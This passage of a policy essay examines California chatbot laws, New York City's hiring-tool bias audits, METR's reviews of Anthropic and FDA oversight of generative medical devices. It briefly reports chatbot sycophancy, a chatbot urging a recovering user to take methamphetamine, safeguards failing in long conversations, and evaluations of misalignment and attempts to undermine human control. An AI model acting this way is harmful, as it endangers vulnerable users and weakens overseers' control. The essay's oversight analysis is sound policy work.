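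The ban also doesn't cover the same model on a parent's phone, because it counts only physical products as toys. It should keep most chatbot toys away from Californian children, at least the toys sold in ordinary shops, but it does almost nothing to improve the models.

### SB 243, duty by duty

Chatbot rules are more likely to affect the underlying model, because the company that offers a chatbot often trained the model too. California's SB 243, signed in October 2025 and in effect since January 2026, applies to "operators", meaning anyone who makes a companion chatbot platform available to users in the state. New York had already enacted a chatbot law, but SB 243 was the first with protections tailored to minors, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*.

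The definition of a companion chatbot covers a system that gives adaptive, human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", even if the company markets it for something else. It excludes customer service bots, video game characters that can talk only about the game, and voice assistants that form no continuing relationship with the user. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection think ChatGPT and Gemini can count as companion chatbots because they remember past chats and use emotional language. If courts agree, a law that looks like a rule for a niche product also covers the most widely used general assistants.

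| Duty under SB 243 | What the operator must do | Where the change falls |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Tell users that the chatbot is artificial, if a reasonable person could think it human | Text on the screen |
| Suicide protocol | Keep and publish a protocol against suicide and self-harm content, with referrals to crisis services; without one, the chatbot may not talk to users | Monitoring and filters around the model, possibly its training |
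| Known minors | Disclose that the chatbot is AI, remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit content | A timer, filters and data on age |
| Warning | Tell all users that companion chatbots may not suit some minors | Text on the screen |
| Yearly report, from 1 July 2027 | Send the state's Office of Suicide Prevention a count of crisis referrals and a description of its protocols | Record-keeping |
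| Private lawsuits | Answer to anyone injured by a violation, who can claim actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees | Pressure on all of the above |

An operator could meet all these duties without changing the model's weights. The suicide protocol comes closest to affecting the model, but ZwillGen expected that operators might need to monitor prompts and replies in real time, which usually means running a second program beside the model. The lawsuits matter more than their place at the bottom of the table suggests, because damages of $1,000 per violation are a serious risk for a company with millions of users. Skadden's *California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting Requirements* (2025) advised operators to comply promptly because of potentially steep damages.

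The duties towards minors applied only when the operator knew that a user was a minor, so an operator that never asked users their age had fewer duties than one that did.

Little is known about the law's effects after its first eleven months. Operators have had to publish their protocols, but their first yearly reports are not due until July 2027. In September 2026, before any reports were due, legislators replaced the duties towards minors with a much longer list in SB 1119, which begins on 1 July 2027. The drafting seems to leave a gap from January to July 2027, because the section of SB 1119 that deletes the old duties has no delayed start and California statutes normally take effect on 1 January. Unless another law covers those six months, operators will have no statutory duty to remind a teenager to take a break.

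### From AB 1064 to Adam's Law

SB 243 was the milder of two bills Newsom considered in October 2025. The other, the California Legislature's *AB 1064* (2025), would have prohibited offering children a companion chatbot that was "foreseeably capable" of harms such as encouraging self-harm or violence or engaging in sexually explicit interactions. Newsom vetoed it because he feared that such a broad restriction might amount to a total ban on minors using these tools.

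Of the bills discussed here, AB 1064 would probably have put the most pressure on the underlying models. A filter reduces how often a chatbot does something terrible, but it can't show that the chatbot is incapable of it. An operator would therefore have had to obtain a model with much stronger safety training than anyone sells, or shut children out. Most would surely have shut them out, as Newsom feared. Oddly, he accepted that result for toys eleven months later, though a seven-year-old loses less without a talking toy than a sixteen-year-old does without a chatbot tutor.

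After the veto, Common Sense Media, a child advocacy group that had co-sponsored the bill, and OpenAI, whose lobbyists had opposed it, each proposed a California ballot measure. In January 2026 they dropped these and backed a joint measure, as KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot* reported. According to Common Sense Media (2026), it would have required age checks, parental controls and protection against emotional manipulation and simulated romance. According to LAist, some child-safety advocates complained that Common Sense Media had negotiated alone with OpenAI and that the text was not protective enough.

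The legislature passed SB 1119, which Newsom signed on the same day as the toy ban. It is named Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT. Under the enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), an operator faced with a credible and imminent threat of self-harm must either notify a linked parent or give the child quick access to a crisis line. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, described a stricter rule, under which operators must alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm.

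Several other duties affect the model more directly than anything in SB 243. Before an operator releases a new or substantially modified chatbot, it must assess the risks to children, summarise how it evaluated each kind of harm, and document what it did to reduce them. Replacing the model inside a chatbot would often count as a substantial modification, so a new model will tend to require a new assessment. One assessment can cover a set of comparable chatbots, and an operator can reuse an assessment it made under another law if the scope is similar, which should limit the paperwork.

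The operator must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from doing fourteen listed things to a child, including expressing romantic interest, claiming to be sentient, discouraging breaks, encouraging reliance on it for emotional support, and "using excessive praise or flattery". Researchers call this kind of flattery sycophancy, and it comes largely from training, as with the agreeable model in the bear and the résumé screener. The committee's staff cited an experiment in which a chatbot encouraged a man who was trying to quit methamphetamine to take some to get through his working week. OpenAI and Google train the models behind their own chatbots, so this product rule gives them a legal reason to reduce sycophancy in the models themselves.

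Whether adults will benefit depends on how operators handle age. SB 1119 lets operators either determine each user's age or give every user the protections for children. The second option would create a single strict version for everyone, and few companies will want it. Unless a parent changes the settings, a child gets at most one hour per session and two hours a day, with no push notifications and mostly no memory of earlier conversations. Adults would face the same limits until the operator actually knew they were not children, so a company whose adult customers use its chatbot all day will check ages instead.

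Once a company can tell adults from children, it can also loosen the adult version. The day after the AB 1064 veto, OpenAI announced that it would allow erotica for verified adults as it rolled out age-gating more fully. In *OpenAI Announces “Erotica” for ChatGPT Days After Lobbying Against Child Safety Legislation* (2025), Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote the vetoed bill, accused the company of choosing "usage-maxxing" over safety. The announcement is evidence that rules protecting children do not reliably make a model stricter for everyone.

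### Has any developer changed a model because of these laws?

OpenAI has changed its products for teenagers. O'Leary (2026), in *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety*, lists parental controls, age prediction and a set of "Under-18 Principles", all added over the previous year. The principles are part of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave. Under them, a model may not engage a minor romantically, foster emotional dependence or pass itself off as a person or a sentient being. In August 2026 the company launched ChatGPT for Teens, and it automatically places users there if they say they are 13 to 17 or its system estimates that they are under 18.

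The overlap with SB 1119 is striking, but the timing makes it hard to credit the statute. According to Gizmodo, ChatGPT for Teens appeared on 18 August, about two weeks before the legislature passed the bill, and the statute's duties on chatbot behaviour don't begin until July 2027. Age-gating was already under way when Newsom signed SB 243, and by then the lawsuit Raine's parents filed against OpenAI in August 2025 had been front-page news for weeks. Lawsuits and press coverage more likely caused the early changes.

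O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president for global policy, attributes the changes to the company's own principles and a commitment by its chief executive, Sam Altman. She would have reason to say so even if lawyers had insisted on them all. While OpenAI was building the teen version, SB 243 was in force, SB 1119 was moving through the legislature and the company was co-sponsoring a ballot measure with similar provisions. The threat of legislation probably made the changes come faster and go further. Legislators may also have based their requirements on what OpenAI had already shown it could do. In its letter to Newsom, *Senate Bill 1119* (2026), OpenAI praised the bill for building on measures the company had "long supported".

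SB 1119 contains some rules that OpenAI would not have chosen. O'Leary's post and the letter both defend memory, which carries information from one conversation to the next, as making ChatGPT safer and more useful for teenagers. The bill requires operators to switch memory off by default for children under 16, and lets them leave it on for older teenagers only with controls that keep safety measures from weakening over time. Its default limits of one and two hours are also stricter than the break reminders, Quiet Hours and Study Hours in the letter. If OpenAI introduces these limits in the summer of 2027, the law will very likely be the cause, but they will be product settings and will not change the model.

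The Under-18 Principles are the most likely to have changed the model itself, because OpenAI wrote them for its models and not only for one app. If OpenAI trains on them, the models behind other companies' products may also have learned something about how to talk to a fourteen-year-old. A companion app that tells the model its user's age could then get better behaviour without asking for it. To confirm this, someone would have to run the same conversations, with the user presented as a child, through the API on models from before and after OpenAI introduced the principles. This test would cost little and give better evidence than further statements from companies and legislators.

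OpenAI's suspension of FoloToy differs from all of these. The company applied an existing contract after bad publicity, and it did not change the model or, as far as its statements show, the policy.

### What the regulators will learn

From July 2027, each chatbot operator will report to the Office of Suicide Prevention how many times its chatbot referred a user to a crisis service in the previous year. The report will also describe the operator's protocols for detecting suicidal thoughts and preventing harmful replies, according to National Law Review. The office will post data from the reports online, without personal information about users.

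Even people who work on suicide prevention will find the count hard to interpret. It rises if more users are in distress, but also if the operator gains users or improves its detection. A careless operator that misses most users in distress will report a reassuringly small number. Operators don't have to name the model or its version in the report, so nobody could use it to find out whether the latest release handles suicidal users worse than the last one.

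SB 1119 will add better information. The Attorney General must open a channel for complaints about companion chatbots by 2028. Operators must keep records of conversations that indicate serious self-harm, or a risk of it, for at least three years after certain incidents, though they don't have to send them to anyone. From 2029, large operators must have outside auditors check their compliance. Earlier drafts of the bill, published by CalMatters (2026), would have sent every audit report to the Attorney General and required a yearly public report on them. Under the final law, the Attorney General receives a summary written by the company and can demand the full report only for cause. Operators with less than $500 million in yearly revenue are exempt from the audits until 2032. SB 53 uses the same figure to separate large frontier developers from the rest, which suggests that in this case legislators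 may have borrowed from the frontier law to write the product law.

Little of this would fit a frontier regulator's definitions. A chatbot's part in one teenager's death falls far below SB 53's threshold for a catastrophe. The underlying facts could still matter to the regulator, because the Assembly committee's staff noted that chatbots' safeguards are known to break down in longer conversations. If they fail when a sixteen-year-old talks to a model for four hours, they may also fail when someone spends four hours trying to get the same model to help with a weapon. The evidence would be in transcripts and audit files, broken down by model version and conversation length, but neither law requires companies to report it that way.

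SB 53's incident reports go to California's Office of Emergency Services, but only the Attorney General can sue for penalties under the law. The Attorney General's office will also hold the complaints and audit summaries about chatbots. If anyone in the state government connects a pattern in children's conversations with a weakness in a frontier model, it will probably be a lawyer in that office who happens to work on both chatbots and frontier models.

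## Have hiring laws built the capacity to audit AI?

Complaints and company summaries are of little use to a state's lawyers unless someone independent has tested the software. New York City was the first place in the world to make companies commission such tests. Its Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, requires a yearly "bias audit" of automated hiring tools. If people who work under product rules gain the skills to audit frontier models later, New York should have produced some of these auditors by now.

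### What Local Law 144 requires

The law covers employers and employment agencies that use an automated employment decision tool, such as a résumé screener, to hire or promote people for jobs in the city. Software counts as such a tool only if the employer relies on its score or ranking alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) point out in *Null Compliance* that when two employers rent the same screener, only one of them may need an audit.

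New York City requires employers that use a covered hiring tool to commission an independent audit every year, publish a summary of the results on their websites and notify candidates in advance. AGORA's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools* reproduces the city's definition of independence. The auditor may not have helped develop, distribute or use the tool, may not work for the employer or vendor during the audit, and may not have a significant financial interest in either. The definition requires impartial judgement but no particular training. The employer picks the auditor. Penalties run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

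### The impact ratio

The main figure in the audit is the impact ratio. For a tool that selects applicants, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants whom the tool selected, and divides it by the highest group's rate. Suppose a screener selects 60 of 200 men and 33 of 150 women. The men's rate is 30% and the women's is 22%, so the women's impact ratio is 22 ÷ 30, or 0.73. The auditor repeats this for racial groups and for combinations of race and sex.

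Federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. The screener in the example falls short, at 0.73. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so the employer could publish that result and keep using the screener. A rejected woman could still sue under ordinary discrimination law and use the employer's audit as evidence.

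The 0.73 alone is weak evidence that the screener treats men and women differently. If it treated them alike, groups of this size would still show a gap of eight percentage points or more about one time in eleven.

Applicants also often leave questions about sex and race blank. Suppose another 50 men and 50 women did so, and the screener selected 25 of these 100 people. If all 25 were men, the women's true ratio would be 0.49. If all 25 were women, the women would have the higher selection rate, and the men's ratio would be 0.83, which passes. The final rule from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (NYC DCWP, 2023) requires auditors to state how many people fell into an unknown category, but that number doesn't show which case is true. In *Auditing the Audits*, a study of published audits, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) found that many tools could be violating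 the four-fifths rule once they allowed for the missing data.

Pooling employers' records can also hide unequal selection rates. CIO Dive reports that an auditor may combine records from several employers that use the same tool, and that each employer may rely on the result if it contributed its own data. Suppose the tool selects 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women at one company, and 30 of 100 men and 46 of 100 women at another. Women's selection rate is 0.6 times men's at the first company, and men's is 0.65 times women's at the second. In the pooled data, the tool selects 80 of 200 men and 76 of 200 women, so both companies can publish a ratio of 0.95.

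When a tool scores applicants without selecting anyone, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median. But if an employer interviews only the ten highest scorers out of 1,000 applicants, all ten could be men even if men and women were equally likely to score above the median.

The bias audit under Local Law 144 covers only race and sex. It omits age, disability and pregnancy, partly because of industry lobbying, according to research that Gerchick and colleagues summarise. Yet the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's first settlement over algorithmic hiring bias, in 2023, concerned software that automatically rejected older applicants, which the audit would not have covered.

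### Who complied

About five months after the law took effect, Wright and colleagues asked 155 students to act as job seekers and look for audits and notices from 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (roughly 5%) and notices from 13 (roughly 3%).

The other 95% did not necessarily break the law. Some may not use such tools, some may have decided that the law did not cover theirs, and others may have commissioned an audit, disliked the result and kept it private. An outsider can't tell these employers apart, a problem the researchers call "null compliance". The possibility of withheld audits also makes the published results hard to interpret. About 96% of the impact ratios the study collected were above 0.8, either because the tools were mostly fair or because employers with bad results kept them private. Withholding a bad audit can be cheaper than publishing it,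 since the researchers calculate a maximum fine of $547,500 a year and a discrimination case can cost far more.

Employers published more audits after New York City's law took effect. Fleischer-Black, in *NYC AI Audit Law*, found five companies' results about two months after that date. Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching over well more than a year and had found 116 audits in 44 reports by November 2024. The audits covered only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although one industry report found that over 98% of those companies use software to track applicants. The city keeps no central collection, some employers replaced each old audit with the new one, and one report disappeared from the web before the researchers had saved it properly.

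Audit providers also had difficulty getting data and worried that the law's vagueness would let bad actors cherry-pick, according to earlier research by Groves and colleagues that Gerchick and colleagues describe. Much of the difficulty arises because the law places its duties on employers, most of whom rent their tools. Neither the employer nor its auditor normally has access to the vendor's training data or the tool's inner workings. Cen and Alur (2024) add in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the city left auditors to decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The rules also do not specify whether the audit should cover the tool alone or the whole hiring process around it.

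Some auditors responded by building better methods. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) adapts the practices of financial auditing and derives criteria for bias audits under the New York law. The audit firm Eticas used software to run the required tests faster. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), by Eticas's founder, Galdon Clavell, and its lead data scientist, González Sendino, describes the tool and lists problems with data reliability and with the metrics themselves. Automation makes the audits cheaper and more consistent, but it also means the market for bias audits can grow without many more trained auditors.

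### Who enforced it

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the city's AI hiring law up to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller judged the enforcement "ineffective". Among 32 companies, the department had found one case of non-compliance and the Comptroller's staff found 17 possible cases, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).

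The department had particular trouble with employers that had not disclosed their use of AI or posted an audit, according to the Comptroller's summary, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted. Those are the employers a regulator most needs to find. Enforcement relied on complaints, but applicants who don't know that software rejected them wouldn't know to complain. Even well-informed applicants might have failed to get a complaint through, since the city's 311 hotline mishandled 75% of the test calls about hiring tools, according to N'dure.

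DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the department agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. In January 2026 DLA Piper told employers to expect a stricter approach. The evidence of change in 2026 is mostly similar advice from law firms and vendors, who gain clients when employers worry. Searching the websites of the same 391 employers again would provide better evidence. If enforcement has improved, many more than 18 should now have an audit online.

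Other states have mostly regulated hiring software without requiring audits. Illinois's ban on discriminatory AI in hiring, HB 3773, took effect in January 2026. It also bars employers from using postcodes as a stand-in for protected groups and requires them to give notice when they use AI in employment decisions. California's Civil Rights Council applied the state's existing discrimination law to automated systems from October 2025. Employers there must keep the relevant records for four years, and a court may consider whether they tested for bias.

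An employer that expects to be in court has good reason to hire a competent auditor, to find any problem before the other side's expert does. It also has reason to keep the results with its lawyers instead of publishing them. Rules like California's could therefore lead to more trained auditors than New York's, but give researchers much less to study.

### What METR did at Anthropic

Auditing a frontier developer is a different job from auditing a hiring tool. The best recent examples of developer audits are the nonprofit METR's reviews of Anthropic, which no law required.

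*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published in October, relied only on the internal version of a report Anthropic had written in August. Anthropic had argued that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low. The reviewers' best guess was that the company was right, mainly because its models were not yet capable enough. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, and redacted nothing.

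METR had far more access for the assessment it published on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people working on it for eleven weeks. They interviewed about 15 of Anthropic's staff and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power and the company's own use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI's help with the research accounted for most of the speed-up.

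Readers can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up competitors. Bot Mutiny lists estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and forecasts, and key intermediate measures among the withheld material. METR had kept the right to disclose that redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of what it could and could not discuss. Partway through the work, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety.

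Still, the access revealed important information. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the central estimate in the private version was just under two, and the company thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public statement was defensible, but a reader would not have guessed that the estimate was so close to 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk from the July models had been low but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

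| | Bias audit under Local Law 144 | METR's reviews of Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | How one tool's selections or scores differ by race and sex | Whether a company's models, and the way it develops them, could lead to catastrophe |
| Access | Applicant records; seldom the vendor's model or training data | An internal report in October; internal data and staff interviews in November |
| Method | A formula fixed by the city | No settled method; benchmarks, interviews and judgement |
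| Independence | No stake in the tool, employer or vendor; the employer chooses and hires the auditor | No payment, only free use of Anthropic's models for the November work; Anthropic controls access and redactions |
| Skills | Statistics, employment law, handling personal records | Machine-learning research, and knowledge of how models can mislead a test |

The two jobs are most alike in their need for independence. One member of METR's November team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down, so METR had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. New York's definition of an independent auditor probably would not have caught this, because it covers auditors who work for the company but not those the company is trying to hire. Many such offers will be made as long as a few rich companies want the same specialists that auditors need.

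The two jobs share some mistakes. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report and noticed that the company had surveyed its staff about what its model could do and counted a missing answer as a "no". Someone who had spent a year handling blank fields on job applications might well have caught that error.

But a bias auditor would have had little to contribute on the main question. New York's auditors calculate an agreed metric, though it is not very informative, while frontier evaluators have no agreed way to answer their much more important questions. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues that talk of "auditing" frontier companies is premature. She says that nobody has settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, and that companies' safety claims are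 too vague to verify or refute. She would rather have outside investigators gather and publish evidence, so that other scientists can judge it and identify weak evaluators. Six weeks later, METR had to publish its most important findings without most of the key evidence.

### The audits Illinois will require

Illinois will nevertheless require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year under SB 315. The requirement starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first meets the definition, if that is later. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the act and assesses its internal compliance controls, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The act also requires auditors to be screened for conflicts of interest and a report to be published, according to Davis Wright Tremaine.

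According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the developer must give the auditor everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of what it has published. New York's bias auditors have no such right against vendors, and neither does METR, which has acknowledged that it could lose future access to companies if it criticises redactions. A legal right of access should make auditors bolder, although the public may still see only a redacted report.

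Law firms describe the scope of the audit differently. Skadden and Wilson Sonsini describe a check on compliance, while Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes an examination of "model risks and mitigations". An auditor checking compliance would ask whether the developer ran the tests its safety framework promised, while one examining risk would ask whether those tests were any good, as METR did in May and October. The compliance reading is narrower and fits better with an assessment of internal controls.

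The auditor must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In accounting, that phrase refers to a detailed set of professional rules. Frontier safety has no comparable rules, and if Cotra is right about the science, nobody could write many of them by 2028.

METR and similar groups have the technical skills for this work, but METR has few people and prefers not to take payment from the companies it evaluates. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. Large consulting and accounting firms know how to assess internal controls and could hire or subcontract the machine-learning expertise, but a firm that also sells services built on a developer's models might fail the conflict-of-interest test. Specialist bias auditors could join such teams but probably could not lead them because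 of the competence clause.

The number of auditors needed is probably small. METR's November project took about 28 person-weeks. If five to ten companies each needed ten times that effort every year, the whole market would employ roughly 30 to 60 people, so it matters less that New York hasn't produced a large profession of AI auditors. Illinois needs a few dozen people who understand frontier models and aren't hoping to work for the companies they audit, and a law on résumé screeners was never likely to train them.

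### Experience or paperwork?

Defenders of Local Law 144 can point to firms that now sell audits, published criteria, and research on what goes wrong. They are right about the research. Gerchick and colleagues make ten recommendations for future audit laws, and drafters can also learn from the city's mistakes. New York let companies decide whether the law applied to them, gave auditors no right to the vendor's data, did not test their competence, and kept no register of results. SB 315 does better on at least the first three because it applies above set levels of computing power and revenue and has clauses on access and competence.

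It is much less clear that Illinois learned this from New York. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) compares the Illinois audits to those under the EU's Digital Services Act, which covers large online platforms, and under South Carolina's design code for children's services. This is a law firm's comparison and doesn't prove what the drafters had in mind. But if legislators took the idea of an audit from a product law, a law on online platforms is at least as likely a source as one on hiring tools.

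The evidence that hiring laws have built an auditing profession is also weaker than the research suggests. Forty-four reports were published in sixteen months, which is fewer than three a month across the whole market. Employers may have commissioned many more privately, giving auditors experience that isn't publicly visible, but most of that experience was in computing a ratio that software can now compute.

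The opposing view is that companies learned from Local Law 144 to comply only on paper. The figures fit this view, but null compliance makes it hard to prove, and the companies that learned to keep quiet were mostly employers, not frontier developers. Developers are more likely to learn the lesson from law firms and consultants, who advise both groups. SB 315 also makes the lesson easy to apply. New York required employers to publish a ratio but set no minimum. Illinois, like California, lets developers write the safety framework they must follow, so a company could promise only what it already does, and an auditor limited to checking compliance could truthfully report that it had kept every promise.

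## How do health regulators handle products built on general-purpose models?

Makers of medical devices also choose much of the evidence about their own products, but the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews that evidence before the riskier devices go on sale and can refuse them. According to MedTech Dive, the FDA has authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but by September 2026 none used generative AI, the kind that writes text or makes images. Most products built on general-purpose models use generative AI, so the FDA's long experience with AI hasn't yet included authorising one.

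### Intended use

American device law is based on a product's intended use, meaning the purpose the seller has for it. The FDA judges this mainly from labels, advertising and design. Software is a medical device if its seller intends it to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent a disease. EU device law starts from much the same idea.

The symptom checker is a device under this test. In 2016 Congress exempted some software that supports medical decisions, but only if a health professional uses it and can independently review the basis for its recommendations. Here the user is a patient with chest pain, so the exemption doesn't apply and the symptom checker remains under FDA authority.

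The agency sorts devices into Class I (low risk), Class II (moderate) and Class III (high). Makers bring most Class II devices to market by showing that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. A new kind of device with low or moderate risk takes the De Novo route, and a Class III device normally needs premarket approval, usually backed by clinical trials. The symptom checker would probably go De Novo, since no comparable generative device has been authorised. Its maker would have to submit it again after any change that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness, or after giving it a major new use. The maker would record smaller changes only in its own quality records.

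A chatbot that answers the same questions avoids all of this if its developer sells it as a general-purpose assistant. That could change if the developer advertised it as a way to detect heart attacks. JD Supra's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator* warns that claims or functions suggesting clinical decision-making can bring even a low-risk product under FDA oversight. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency accepts that "some or all" of the generative tools now used in healthcare may fall outside the focus of its device oversight, but it hasn't said which.

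Without some test of a product's purpose, the FDA would have authority over search engines and medical encyclopaedias. But the test leaves out the products that most people use. A study cited by MedTech Dive found that nearly a quarter of people who use large language models have used one for mental health. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told the publication that commercial chatbots are among the more dangerous applications of generative AI in health. Luis Gil Abinader of the patients' group Generation Patient wants more oversight of these chatbots, however companies market them.

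Regulating products by their intended use also gives companies a reason to be vague about what their products are for. A company that builds a careful symptom checker and advertises it as one has to prove that it works, while a company with a general assistant does not. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at the firm Honigman, said most generative tools on the market are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space", for example by sticking to administrative work. "No one really wants to be the guinea pig," she added. This is one lawyer's impression, but it fits the absence of any authorised generative device. If she is right, the FDA is learning little about general-purpose models from regulating devices, because the companies it could learn from are avoiding device regulation.

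### What the FDA has done since November 2025

On 6 November 2025 the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, discussed generative AI devices for mental health. The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) limited the subject to products intended to diagnose, treat or prevent a psychiatric condition. The chair, Ami Bhatt, opened by saying that the meeting would not focus on broadly available generative tools, according to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025). Experts still raised them, including William Agnew of Carnegie Mellon University, who said that some commercial chatbots falsely claim to be therapists. As of September 2026 the FDA still listed its guidance on clinical evidence for digital mental health devices as "under construction".

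In January 2026 the FDA loosened its guidance on decision support and wellness products. It will ease enforcement for software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment to a clinician, according to The National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026), and will not focus its oversight on wellness products that measure things like blood pressure. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, found it unusual that the agency made more than minor changes without asking for public comment. They also noticed that the commissioner, Marty Makary, presented the documents as promoting innovation in AI, although neither specifically mentions AI. Honigman's *FDA’s Recent Updates to General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Policies* cautions that the changes were not wholesale revisions.

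Even the looser policy depends on a doctor being able to check the software's reasoning. This condition is harder to meet for a general-purpose model than for a simple risk calculator, because the model can write a convincing explanation that has little to do with how it reached its answer.

The FDA's main statement on generative AI is a discussion paper published on 18 August 2026, with 26 questions for the public. The paper assesses risk by how independently the software acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. Independence ranges from software that gives a doctor a risk score, near the low end, to software that orders treatment alone, at the high end. The FDA recognises that a chatbot can become more independent within one conversation, starting with general information and ending with instructions, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach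 for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

Nobody can test every input to software built on a general-purpose model, so the FDA is considering an approach modelled on how doctors qualify. The device would first take benchmark tests of its medical knowledge, analysis, communication and safety behaviour. Clinical checks would follow, scaled to the risk. One option is "shadow deployment", in which the device runs in a real clinic but its outputs don't affect anyone's care. The FDA also asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards.

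FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* is neither draft nor final guidance, so it is not binding. It also leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers. The FDA published a similar paper on AI in 2019, followed by an action plan in 2021 and its key guidance years later. Based on that history, Covington thinks formal policy on generative AI could be months or years away.

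### When the developer updates or withdraws the model

The maker of a symptom checker built on another company's model doesn't control that model. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) lists refusal behaviour, content policies, output formatting and version control among the safety-critical features that a third-party model may influence. It adds that the device maker may have limited access to information about the model. If the developer retrained the model to be more cautious, the symptom checker could start sending everyone with a headache to the emergency room, even though its maker had changed nothing.

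The device maker is still responsible when its product is built on a general-purpose model, because the FDA expects it to evaluate the finished device. Under ordinary device law, an update that could significantly affect safety would need a new submission. But the maker can't submit a change it doesn't know about, and the model's developer may retire the old version before the FDA finishes its review. No generative device has been through the process, so nobody has had to deal with these problems in practice.

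The FDA's best existing tool is the predetermined change control plan. The maker describes in its original submission which changes it expects, how it will test each one and what results it will accept. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new submission. The FDA accepted the first such plans in 2020, before Congress authorised them. A plan for the symptom checker might commit its maker to rerun a fixed set of cases on every new version of the model, have clinicians review a sample of the results, and switch only if the new version does at least as well as the old one. This works only if the model's developer announces updates and keeps the old version available during the tests. The FDA has therefore asked what contracts and technical controls device makers could use to detect and respond to changes in the model.

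The withdrawal of a model is harder to plan for. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5 in June, a cleared device running on it would have stopped working, because FDA clearance does not entitle a device maker to keep using the model. The maker could have moved to another model at once and risked selling an unauthorised device, or left patients without the device while the FDA reviewed the replacement. A change plan that named a tested substitute would have solved the problem. So would using a model with published weights, which the maker could freeze and run on its own computers. Strict rules on changes may therefore push medical companies towards open-weight models, whose developers can neither monitor misuse nor fix a fault in copies already in use.

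The FDA's most promising idea for model governance is the "foundation model device master file". A developer could voluntarily give the agency confidential information about its model, and device makers could refer to the file in their own submissions without seeing it. Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer at Morrison Foerster, compared it to the file that a gel capsule maker might keep with the FDA for the drug companies it supplies. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reported that filing would not authorise the model for any medical use.

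If the FDA adopts master files and the large developers use them, product regulation will regularly give a federal agency information about general-purpose models, which would be good evidence that product rules help. For now, the idea is only a question in a discussion paper, and a developer has little reason to take part unless it wants medical customers. The FDA would also keep the files confidential, so the state officials who receive incident reports under SB 53 would have no obvious way to see them.

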